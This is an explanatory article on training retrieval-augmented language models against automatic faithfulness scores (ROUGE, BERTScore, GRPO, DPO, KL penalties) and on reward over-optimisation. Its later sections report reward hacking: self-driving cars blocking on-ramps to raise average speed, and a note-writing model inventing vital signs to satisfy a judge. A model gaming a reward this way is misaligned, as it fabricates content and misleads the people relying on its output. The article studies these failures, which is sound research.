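# Automatic scores as rewards for faithfulness in retrieval-augmented generation, and what goes wrong when they are over-optimised

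## Faithfulness to retrieved evidence, and how a score becomes a reward

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches passages relevant to a question, and a language model uses them as evidence to write an answer. An answer is faithful when the passages support everything it claims. Models often add unsupported claims. Checking for these by hand is slow, so developers compute a score for each answer and train the model to score higher. A score used this way is a proxy reward, a substitute for the quality people want. Whether a higher score brings more faithful answers, and whether those answers are still worth reading, depends on the score and on how strongly the model is optimised for it.

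Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks and stored each one as a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. Their retriever turned a question into a vector too and picked the closest chunks. A second model, the generator, read the question with those chunks and wrote the answer. A developer can update such a system by replacing the stored chunks, and a reader can look up where an answer came from. But the generator also retains what it memorised in training. On Natural Questions, a standard question-answering test, the system was right 11.8% of the time even when no retrieved passage contained the answer. Those answers were accurate but not faithful, because the retrieved passages didn't support them, and a generator that draws on its memory in this way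 also adds false claims. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined the summaries that Google places above its search results, a feature with more than two billion users, and found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of 98,020 claims.

### Supported, true, relevant, complete

The definition of faithfulness comes from research on summarisation. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) calls a summary hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the source document. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document count as supported. The paper distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent the document's content, from extrinsic ones, which add information that isn't in it. Given an article about the race for London mayor, one system made an intrinsic error by calling the candidate Sadiq Khan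 a former mayor. Another made an extrinsic error by dating the election to 2016, a year the article never mentioned.

The year was right, though. Factual correctness is agreement with the world, whatever the evidence contains, so an answer can be correct or faithful without being both. If the retriever returns a mistaken document and the model repeats it accurately, *CTRL-RAG* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) calls the answer "faithfully wrong".

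Researchers have disagreed about how strictly to treat claims that the source doesn't support. Maynez and colleagues argued that such additions are acceptable when they are true and make a summary better. But over 90% of the unsupported additions ("extrinsic hallucinations") in their sample were erroneous, which is a reason to allow none. The share has probably fallen since their 2020 study, but readers still have no quick way to tell good additions from bad ones.

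An answer can also be entirely faithful but useless, because faithfulness doesn't measure relevance (whether the answer addresses the question) or completeness (whether it covers everything the question asks for). *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of answers about long documents, gives the example of a user who asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell and is told that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The company's financial report fully supports that reply, so the benchmark separately tests whether a response deals with the request at all. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) keeps this test and the faithfulness test in the updated version, and counts an answer as accurate only if it passes both.

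Some researchers use "faithful" in another sense, to mean that the passage, or the model's written reasoning, played a part in producing the answer. A model that has memorised the capital of Germany may write "Berlin" and then cite whichever passage agrees, so the citation is correct even though the passage contributed nothing. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation and report it in up to 57% of citations. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, raise a similar worry about search agents, which are models that search repeatedly and write out their reasoning between searches. They examined Search-R1, an agent whose training rewarded only correct final answers. On a set of questions that need several documents, a judge model accepted only about 56% of its reasoning steps as properly grounded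 in what it had just retrieved. Most faithfulness rewards compare only finished texts, so they cannot establish how an answer was produced. They aim only at whether the evidence supports it.

### The Harrow Bridge

A small example makes these distinctions easier to keep apart. The bridge, its designer and its cost are fictional.

- **Passage:** "The Harrow Bridge opened to traffic on 4 May 1931. It was designed by Ada Lindqvist and cost 2.1 million crowns."
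- **Question:** When did the Harrow Bridge open, and who designed it?
- **Reference answer** (a stored model answer, written by a person or a stronger model, for comparison with outputs): "The Harrow Bridge opened in 1931 and was designed by Ada Lindqvist."

Five candidate answers follow.

| | Candidate | Faithful? | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Ada Lindqvist drew up the plans for the crossing, which carried its first traffic in 1931." | Yes | Yes |
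| B | "The Harrow Bridge opened in 1913 and was designed by Ada Lindqvist." | No, the year is wrong | No, it misleads |
| C | The passage, copied word for word | Yes | Yes, plus a cost that nobody asked about |
| D | "The Harrow Bridge was opened and had a designer." | Yes | No |
| E | "I'm sorry, but I can't answer that question." | Nothing in it needs support | No |

A shares few words with the reference answer, and B shares all but one. One wrong claim makes B unfaithful, even though its other claim is sound. C copies the passage, which does little harm here because the passage is two sentences long. Copying several pages of evidence would not answer the reader's question.

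Writing D doesn't require the passage, because the question already assumes that the bridge opened and that somebody designed it. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) call such sentences vacuous in *Copying Is Not Grounding*. They test whether an automatic checker would accept the sentence if given the question instead of the passages.

E is a refusal that makes no claims about the bridge, so its share of supported claims is zero divided by zero. How to score it is therefore a matter of convention. A different refusal, "The passage does not give the year", would be unfaithful because the passage does give it. If the retriever had fetched the wrong passage, a refusal would be the best of the five responses.

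### From score to training signal

The language model in training is called the policy. Pham and colleagues set out the full arrangement for RAG. The policy receives the question and the passages and writes an answer of n sentences. A checker, which is a second model that estimates whether passages support a sentence, returns a probability g for each sentence. The sentence counts as supported if g reaches a threshold κ. The reward is the share that pass:

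R = (number of sentences with g ≥ κ) / n

Any other score could replace R. In each round of training, the policy generates several answers to the same question, each answer is scored, and an update to the policy's parameters makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The next round uses new answers from the updated policy.

The update needs some standard for what counts as a high score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics, takes the standard from the other answers to the same question. Each answer gets a number called its advantage:

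advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update then weights every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer by this advantage. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely, and a negative one less likely.

Suppose the policy samples answers A, B, C and D, and the checker makes no mistakes. Every sentence in A, C and D has support, so each of those answers gets a reward of 1. B's only sentence contains a wrong year, so B gets 0. The mean reward is 0.75. The squared deviations are 0.0625 three times and 0.5625 once, which average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875, or 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives 0.25 / 0.433, or +0.58, for A, C and D, and −0.75 / 0.433, or −1.73, for B.

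Training makes B rarer, as it should. But it reinforces D, which gives the reader no information, exactly as much as A, even though the checker is flawless.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between B and the other answers. If a finer-grained score had given B 0.9 and the others 1, the four advantages would have been the same. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related effect across questions, where the standard deviation is small and the advantages grow when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. So on a question where nothing else separates the answers, a slight quirk in the score can change the policy as much as a real error does. If all the answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

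Direct preference optimization (DPO) works from pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start with a fixed collection of answer pairs in which one answer carries the label "better", and adjust the policy to minimise

−log σ( β log [π(better) / π₀(better)] − β log [π(worse) / π₀(worse)] )

Here π is the probability the policy gives an answer, π₀ is the answer's probability under the starting model, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how closely the policy stays tied to the starting model. Each update raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one, most strongly for pairs the policy ranks in the wrong order. The method originally used labels from people. To train on an automatic score, a developer instead labels the higher-scoring answer as better, as Pham and colleagues do in one of their comparisons.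 Under their reward, A would be preferred to B.

Best-of-n selection generates n answers, scores them and shows the reader the highest-scoring one, without changing the model. A developer can also use these top-scoring answers as training examples. *DeepSeekMath* describes a closely related method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains on the sampled solutions whose final answers are correct.

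Nothing in a reward keeps the policy's prose normal, so developers usually add a brake, the KL penalty. The letters stand for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the one that training began with. Training then maximises

reward − β × divergence

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward model is accurate only on text like its training text, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The penalty's weight, β, varies considerably. *DeepSeekMath* and Pham and colleagues both set it to 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 0.001 for the reasoning model R1-Zero, whose developers replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. With a moving reference, the penalty slows the policy's drift but doesn't limit how far it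 can eventually go.

### Millions of judgements

All these methods require judgements, and GRPO requires the most. Each training step for R1-Zero used 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 answers to score, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million scored answers. Smaller runs need fewer, but they also score several answers per question. Pham and colleagues sample eight, and *DeepSeekMath* uses 64.

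People can assess far fewer answers than an automatic score can. Maynez and colleagues had a test set of 11,334 articles but judged summaries for only 500 of them, because the full set would have cost too much. Each article had five single-sentence summaries, and three trained annotators judged each summary, which made 7,500 judgements. Longer answers take more work because, as Jacovi and colleagues point out, someone has to inspect every claim. Even with unlimited money, human raters would hold up every step of GRPO, because it scores answers that the current policy has just written and no one can label in advance.

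R1-Zero's developers avoided this because its tasks were mathematics, code and logic. A maths answer can be compared with the correct one, and a program passes its tests or fails them. They kept learned reward models out of that part of the training because they had seen policies engage in reward hacking, which means raising the reward in ways that do not serve its purpose. No such rule can check faithfulness, because whether a passage supports a freely worded sentence depends on meaning, and every cheap way of judging that is an approximation. Better approximations can also be expensive. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) note that using a large language model as judge becomes very expensive when GRPO needs several verdicts for every prompt.

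Developers have tried five families of score as rewards for faithfulness: word overlap with a reference answer, embedding similarity to a reference answer, question-answering agreement, entailment and claim checkers, and learned reward models together with language-model judges. A score that ranks finished answers well will not necessarily work well as a training reward.

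## Likeness to a reference answer: ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore

The oldest scores for generated text compare the model's answer with a reference answer. ROUGE and BLEU count the words and phrases the two texts share, and BERTScore compares their words by meaning. Researchers built these scores to evaluate summaries, translations and image captions, and developers later used them as training rewards. None of the three takes the retrieved passages as input.

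### Counting shared words

Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, wanted a cheap substitute for human graders of summaries. Even simple manual checks for one evaluation conference would have taken over 3,000 hours. ROUGE-N looks at n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, and computes how many of the reference's n-grams turn up in the answer:

ROUGE-N = (reference n-grams also found in the answer) / (all n-grams in the reference)

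This is a measure of recall, meaning how much of the reference the answer recovers. Extra words in the answer cost nothing.

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS) instead, the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference has m words and the answer has k, then

recall R = LCS / m

precision P = LCS / k

F = (1 + β²)PR / (R + β²P)

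Precision is the share of the answer that matches, so padding lowers it. The number β sets the weight of recall. For the conference, Lin made β so large that only recall mattered. With β = 1, the formula simplifies to F1 = 2 × LCS / (m + k), the version used in the calculations below.

In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one two-word sequence with it, so ROUGE-2 scores them equally. ROUGE-L gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.5, because the first has three of the reference's words in order and the second has two.

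BLEU is two years older and comes from machine translation. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, introduced it, and they explain its design again in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (2002). It starts from precision, the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the reference, for runs of one to four words. A word that the answer repeats counts only as often as it occurs in the reference, so repeating a matching word doesn't help. The score is

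BLEU = BP × exp( ¼ log p₁ + ¼ log p₂ + ¼ log p₃ + ¼ log p₄ )

where pₙ is the precision for runs of n words. Precision alone would favour very short answers, since a single matching word has a precision of 1. The brevity penalty BP corrects for this. It equals 1 when the answer is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the answer. In their original use, both lengths and all the counts covered a whole test set of translations, not a single sentence.

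### The Harrow Bridge under ROUGE-L

The reference answer from the earlier example is "The Harrow Bridge opened in 1931 and was designed by Ada Lindqvist". Answer B repeats it but changes the year to 1913. Both texts have 12 words and their longest common subsequence has 11, so the F1 is 11/12, or about 0.92.

Answer A is the faithful paraphrase: "Ada Lindqvist drew up the plans for the crossing, which carried its first traffic in 1931." Five of its 16 words also occur in the reference, counting "the" once. But the designer's name comes first in A and last in the reference, and a common subsequence must keep the words in order. The longest one is "the … in 1931", which has three words and gives an F1 of 6/28, or about 0.21.

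| Candidate | Words | LCS | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, the wrong year | 12 | 11 | 0.92 |
| C, the copied passage | 21 | 10 | 0.61 |
| D, "was opened and had a designer" | 9 | 5 | 0.48 |
| A, the faithful paraphrase | 16 | 3 | 0.21 |
| E, the refusal | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The one answer that misinforms the reader comes top. Even D, which contains no information, scores more than twice as high as A.

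BLEU ranks A and B in the same order. B shares 11 of its 12 single words with the reference, 9 of its 11 word pairs, 7 of its 10 triples and 5 of its 9 runs of four, so its BLEU is about 0.73. A shares no run of three words with the reference, so p₃ is zero, which makes the whole score zero unless the software adds a smoothing correction.

If GRPO sampled A, B, C and D and used ROUGE-L as its reward, the advantages would be −1.34 for A, +1.44 for B, +0.21 for C and −0.30 for D. With a perfect checker as the reward, B was the only answer with a negative advantage. The ROUGE-L update would make the false answer more likely and the good paraphrase less likely.

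Lin compares an answer with each reference and keeps the best score, so adding a second reference worded like A would raise A's score a lot. Extra references can never lower the best score, so B would still score at least 0.92 however many correct references a developer added.

### Matching words by meaning

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed BERTScore to recognise paraphrases, which exact word matching can miss. In their example, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars", which is closer in meaning. BERTScore replaces exact matches with embeddings, lists of numbers that BERT or a similar language model produces to represent each token in its context. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point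 in the same direction.

Each token in the reference then takes the most similar token in the answer as its partner, and each token in the answer does the same with the reference. Several tokens can share a partner, and a choice made for one token doesn't restrict the others, which is why the method is called greedy matching. With x for the reference, y for the answer and |x| and |y| for their lengths in tokens:

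recall R = (1/|x|) × sum over tokens in x of their highest similarity to any token in y

precision P = (1/|y|) × sum over tokens in y of their highest similarity to any token in x

BERTScore F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A should gain from this. "Bridge" can pair with "crossing" and "designed" with "plans", and the designer's name counts wherever it appears. But B gains too. Eleven of its words are the same as the reference's, and "1913" will probably match "1931" closely, since both are years and both follow "opened in". Suppose, for illustration, that each word is one token, that the similarity of the two years is 0.9 and that the other pairs score 1. B's BERTScore is then 11.9/12, or 0.99. Even if the similarity of the two years were 0, the average would still be 11/12, the same as B's ROUGE-L score. Averaging over tokens limits how much one wrong token can lower the score, even when the answer's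 correctness depends on that token.

Zhang and colleagues offer an optional weighting that gives rare tokens more influence, which should make a year count more than "the". In their translation tests, it helped slightly in some cases and not at all in others. Without this weighting, common words can dominate. *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics* (2020) removed words from image captions and found that every metric it tested penalised the loss of "a" more than the loss of "people". When "a" was missing, BLEU fell by 53.8% and BERTScore by 12.9%.

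### Changed numbers, swapped names and negation

Published tests support the worry about B. In *FinNuE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) took sentences from financial news, company filings and social media and changed only the numbers. "The company reported a 2% revenue increase" and the same sentence with 20% have a BERTScore of 0.97. An increase of 4% scored as closer to one of 40% (0.976) than to one of 3.56% (0.964). Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens and breaks "3.56" into three pieces, and partly to greedy matching, which pairs "4" with "40" because they look alike. A version of BERT trained on financial text did no better.

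The 0.97 is less damaging to BERTScore than it looks, because raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range. Zhang and colleagues recommend rescaling them so that random pairs of sentences score near zero. Rescaling doesn't change which of two answers scores higher, and that order matters most in training. Huang and colleagues found mixed results on order. Among several altered versions of one sentence, BERTScore ranked the version with the nearest number above the one with the farthest in 83% to 92% of cases. When they compared across different sentences, accuracy fell to 67% for random changes and to 48%, about chance, for rule-based ones. For faithfulness, though, the size of the numerical gap doesn't matter, since 1932 and 1913 are equally unsupported if the passage gives 1931.

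*MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2022) contains the test closest to the comparison between A and B. It pairs each reference with a paraphrase and with a near-copy that contains one serious error, and checks which of the two a metric scores higher. For the reference "Emerging economies will remain weak", the paraphrase replaces "economies" with "markets", and the near-copy replaces "will" with "won't". In another example, trade of more than $100 billion becomes "one hundred billion dollars" in the paraphrase and $814 billion in the near-copy. Other near-copies change a name, a pronoun or a noun. BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore performed at or below chance on the test suite, so on the whole they gave the false sentence the higher score at least as often as the true one.

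Chen and Eger chose their pairs to be hard, with false sentences as similar to the reference as possible and true ones that look different. They also report that on an easier set of comparisons, by Karpinska and colleagues, recent metrics like BERTScore mostly picked the better translation over 95% of the time. The result depends on what the false sentence is compared with. In training, a false answer is compared with the policy's other sampled answers to the same question, and the correct answers that score below it are those in unusual wording.

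Other tests point the same way with less force:

- Zhang and colleagues tried sentence pairs in which swapped words change the meaning, such as flights from New York to Florida and flights from Florida to New York. They measured how often a true paraphrase outscores a false one, where guessing gives 0.5. BLEU reached 0.53, ROUGE-L 0.54 and BERTScore 0.69.
- *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) searched for damaging edits that leave BERTScore high. It found many among numbers, dates and pronouns, and in some of its printed examples the score rose slightly after the damage. The trick worked on only some of the texts.
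- In text generated from data, *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) found that most metrics failed to notice when names were missing. BERTScore did cope well with numbers written out as words, which is the kind of paraphrase it should tolerate.
- *RoMe* (2022) replaced names and other entities and compared several scores with human ratings of the altered texts. The rank correlation was about 0.05 for BLEU and 0.1 for BERTScore, where 1 would be a perfect match. The paper's own metric managed only 0.14 to 0.19, so the test was hard for everyone.

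Retraining can fix some of these failures. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) retrained two model-based similarity scores to detect negation. Both became far better at it and remained sensitive to dropped and repeated words. But at least one still missed swapped words, so the retraining fixed only one type of error.

### The case for rewarding likeness

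One reason to use these scores, despite their many known faults, is that they take very little computation. Papineni (2002) described BLEU as "cheap, fast, and good", and the first two are beyond dispute. A common BLEU program scored 2,998 translated sentences in 5.4 seconds, and BERTScore took 15.6 seconds on a single graphics card of the time. ROUGE and BLEU also always give the same score for the same two texts, and anyone can check that score by hand. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that, with good references, BLEU agrees with human preferences nearly as often as large reward models do.

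Using likeness to a reference answer as a reward for faithfulness assumes that the reference is correct, that an answer is more likely to be correct the more it resembles the reference, and that correct answers are faithful. If all three assumptions hold, training a model to produce answers that resemble the reference also trains it to keep its answers faithful to the evidence.

The first premise is the safest, at least for short factual questions, where somebody can look up the answer. It is weaker for long explanations. ELI5, a dataset of questions that need answers of a paragraph or more, takes its references from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where users post whatever they believe to be a good answer. These answers are hard to check. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021), most of the people who judged ELI5 answers were computer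 science graduate students, and they often didn't know enough about the topic to assess correctness. References can also contain claims that go beyond the evidence.

Even a correct reference is only one correct answer among many. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of how researchers test hallucination detectors, gives the example of the question "What is one element a topographic map shows?" The reference answer is "Relief", and the model's answer, "Elevation", gets a ROUGE score of zero even though it is also correct.

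### Does likeness track correctness?

The second premise matters most, and the early evidence for it was impressive. Papineni and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.99 between BLEU and English speakers' ratings of translations from Chinese. But that correlation came from only five data points, the average scores of three translation programs and two human translators. Averaging over many sentences cancels out chance differences in wording. A training reward has to rank individual answers to the same question, so it doesn't benefit from this averaging.

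Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, measured how well automatic scores match human ratings of individual summaries. They used 500 news articles with five summaries each, and five crowd workers had rated every summary from −1 to 1. The rank correlation between ROUGE-L and the ratings was 0.27. It was 0.31 for BLEU, computed on runs of up to four words, and also for the cosine similarity of BERT embeddings of the whole texts, a cruder measure similar to BERTScore. They also tested whether the scores could identify good summaries, defined as those with an average rating of at least 0.5 that ranked in the top two of the five. Only 39% of the summaries that ROUGE-L identified as good met this definition, and none of the 12 metrics they tried reached 50%. The workers rated overall quality, so this is evidence about how likeness to a reference relates to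 quality rather than truth, but a reward that can't identify good texts gives the policy poor guidance about anything, including truth.

Krishna and colleagues then showed that an answer can score well without being useful. They built a system for ELI5 that topped the public leaderboard, and compared its ROUGE-L score (multiplied by 100) with those of deliberately useless answers and human-written ones.

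| Answer to an ELI5 question | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| An answer to a random, unrelated training question | 16.2 |
| The RAG system of Lewis and colleagues | 16.1 |
| The question itself, copied five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human answer, scored against the other human answers | 21.2 |
| The leaderboard-topping system | 24.4 |

The copied question shares its key terms with any sensible answer, and each extra copy can lengthen the common subsequence by matching the next shared word in order. The new system scored three points higher than the human answers, but when Krishna and colleagues had people compare the two directly, they preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%, with the rest ties. ELI5 is an extreme case because open questions such as "What causes traffic?" have many good answers that share few words.

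Short factual answers ought to suit these scores better. Researchers often label an answer as hallucinated if its ROUGE-L F1 with the reference is below 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* tested ROUGE-L on 200 short answers that a small Mistral model had given to real Google queries. Three people judged whether each answer was correct, and the study compared their judgements with the results from ROUGE-L and from a language model acting as judge.

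| | Precision | Recall | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |
| Language-model judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |

Recall is the share of wrong answers that the method flagged, and precision is the share of flagged answers that were wrong. ROUGE-L caught nearly all the wrong answers but also flagged a great many right ones. The agreement figures appear to be values of Cohen's kappa, not percentages. On that scale, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and the human annotators reached 0.799 among themselves.

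The paper's discussion of these results says that ROUGE has high precision but misses many hallucinations, which is the reverse of what the table shows. The abstract and the examples match the table. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, the model replied that it "was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813". The reference is "1813". One of the reply's 12 words matches, so the F1 is 2/13, or 0.15, and a correct answer counts as a hallucination. The paper describes this as the most frequent type of error. ROUGE also makes the opposite error, passing "23 episodes" because it has an F1 of 0.5 with the correct "24 episodes".

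The study chose the 200 answers from cases where ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so the table exaggerates how badly ROUGE-L does on ordinary answers. Across three full datasets, with the judge's labels used in place of human ones, ROUGE scored a right answer above a wrong one 83% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. BERTScore did so 73% to 77% of the time. When the models were first given five examples of short answers, the figures for ROUGE rose to between 88% and 92%, which means that ROUGE partly measures whether an answer has the same format as the reference.

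Length is the clearest case of this. The study duplicated sentences in the model's answers, which adds no information, and measured how well a hallucination detector then matched ROUGE's labels. On the Google queries, the detector's score (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect match) rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and 0.964 after four. It also rose on the other two datasets. The detector was no better at finding false claims, but the repetition had changed the ROUGE labels. In the Harrow Bridge example, the reference answer written out twice has an F1 of 24/36, or 0.67, against the original. Written out six times, it scores 24/84, or 0.29, and falls below the threshold.

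Repetition raised the score in ELI5 but lowers it here, because the references are paragraphs in ELI5 and often only a word or two in the Google queries. In both cases, a policy could raise its score by adjusting the length of its answers to match the references, without changing how many of its claims are true.

### Does correctness track faithfulness?

*The Illusion of Progress* used questions without passages, so its results concern only factual correctness. Applying such results to faithfulness requires the third premise, which fails whenever a model answers from memory. ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore can't detect this failure. They are computed from only the reference and the answer, so changing the evidence without changing the answer leaves the score the same.

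Krishna and colleagues replaced the passages their system had retrieved with random paragraphs from Wikipedia and had it answer the same questions again. ROUGE-L barely changed, falling from 24.42 to 24.20. Human readers also had trouble choosing: 40% preferred the answers written with the retrieved passages, 33% preferred those written with random ones, and 27% called it a tie. The similar scores correctly reflected that the answers were about equally good, but did not show how little the answers depended on the retrieved passages.

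ELI5 probably made this easier than other datasets would. At least 81% of its validation questions had a paraphrase in the training data, so the system could often rely on what it had already learned. Krishna and colleagues recommend repeating the random-passage test whenever researchers report results for long answers, because otherwise a system can top the leaderboard, as theirs did, without anyone noticing that it doesn't use the passages it retrieves.

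## Why a score that ranks answers well can still train a model badly

Some scores fail on ordinary sentences, as ROUGE-L did on the Harrow Bridge question. Others agree well with human judgement but still make a model worse when developers use them as training rewards. The usual reason is over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising the proxy reward after the quality it stands for has levelled off or started to fall.

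### Noise, bad proxies and over-optimisation

A noisy score doesn't have this effect by itself. Suppose a checker's errors are random and have nothing to do with the text. Training then selects partly for good answers and partly for lucky errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out how the two divide. If quality and error are independent, follow normal distributions and average zero, an answer with score s has an expected quality of

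s × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If quality and noise have equal variances, half of any rise in the score reflects a rise in quality. More optimisation still improves quality, so this kind of noise can't explain a decline in quality.

A score that was wrong from the start is a separate problem. ROUGE-L put the false answer B above the paraphrase A, so the very first update would make the policy worse. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, leave such scores out of their definition of reward hacking. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the outputs of a base policy, the model before training. Reward hacking then occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars earn reward for the average speed of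 all vehicles. Among ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. The trained cars block the on-ramps, which keeps the motorway fast and strands everyone who is waiting to join it. (Over-optimisation is a slightly broader idea, since quality can fall from its peak without dropping below where it began.)

### Tested on answers that the policy stops writing

To test a faithfulness score, a developer collects answers from existing models, has people label them, and checks that the score agrees with the labels. This shows that the score works on answers like those. Training then moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, including answers that the original models almost never wrote and nobody labelled. The score may be wrong about these answers, and the developer's check would not have revealed it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this extremal Goodhart, after the economist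 Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) shows this happening in a task close to RAG. A small Qwen model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, and a second Qwen model judged how complete the notes were. The judge gave credit for documented vital signs such as blood pressure, even invented ones. Before training, the researchers tried to correct the judge. They had a much stronger model label eight notes from the untrained model, then revised the judge's instructions to fit the labels.

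The correction failed because the fault was rare. Only 1.6% of the untrained model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs, so eight random notes had about an 88% chance of including none of these. After 128 training updates against the corrected judge, the share had risen to 19.8%. The completeness score had also risen, but the stronger model's rating of the notes had fallen from 0.651 to 0.563. The same number of labels worked far better in a second run, where the eight notes came mostly from the kind of output that training against the uncorrected judge would produce. The share of notes with three or more invented signs ended at 1.0% and the rating at 0.658. No physicians rated these notes, so the result depends on the stronger model's judgement.

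Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that a perfectly accurate reward model trained a policy worse than less accurate ones did, because it gave the policy's answers nearly equal scores. Small gaps between scores give a policy little to learn from. This would probably be less of a problem with GRPO, because it rescales the gaps.

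### The gold-model experiment

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They scored 100,000 pairs of answers with this "gold" model and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised a GPT-3 policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

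The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. To compare runs, they measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point as d = √KL, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For best-of-n selection, the divergence follows directly from n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), and picking the best of 60,000 gives about 10. Two simple curves fitted the gold score, measured as the gain over the untrained policy:

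best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The constant a sets the initial gain per unit of distance, and b sets the penalty for going too far. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. It falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

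Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Increasing the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters barely changed the distance at which the gold score peaked. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so a divergence that is safe under one method can be excessive under the other.

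Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, and give answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy learns to give longer answers higher scores, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after the extra words have stopped helping.

The study used models from the GPT-3 era, and its gold model could miss the same errors as the proxies, which would hide some of the damage. But later work has repeatedly found the same rise and fall in quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, which train no separate reward model. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large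 Models* (2026), describes the pattern as consistent across training methods and model sizes.

The main addition concerns data. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They derive that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

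√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence the developer allows. With noiseless labels, the predicted dependence on M accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. The returns are poor. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 and √log M by only 1.4. The formula also suggests how far to train, since a divergence much beyond log M uses up information that the labels never contained.

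### What a KL penalty does and doesn't change

The obvious defence is the KL penalty, whose weight is β. Its effect has an exact form. Setting the derivative of the penalised reward with respect to each answer's probability to zero, with the probabilities required to sum to 1, gives the optimum:

final probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

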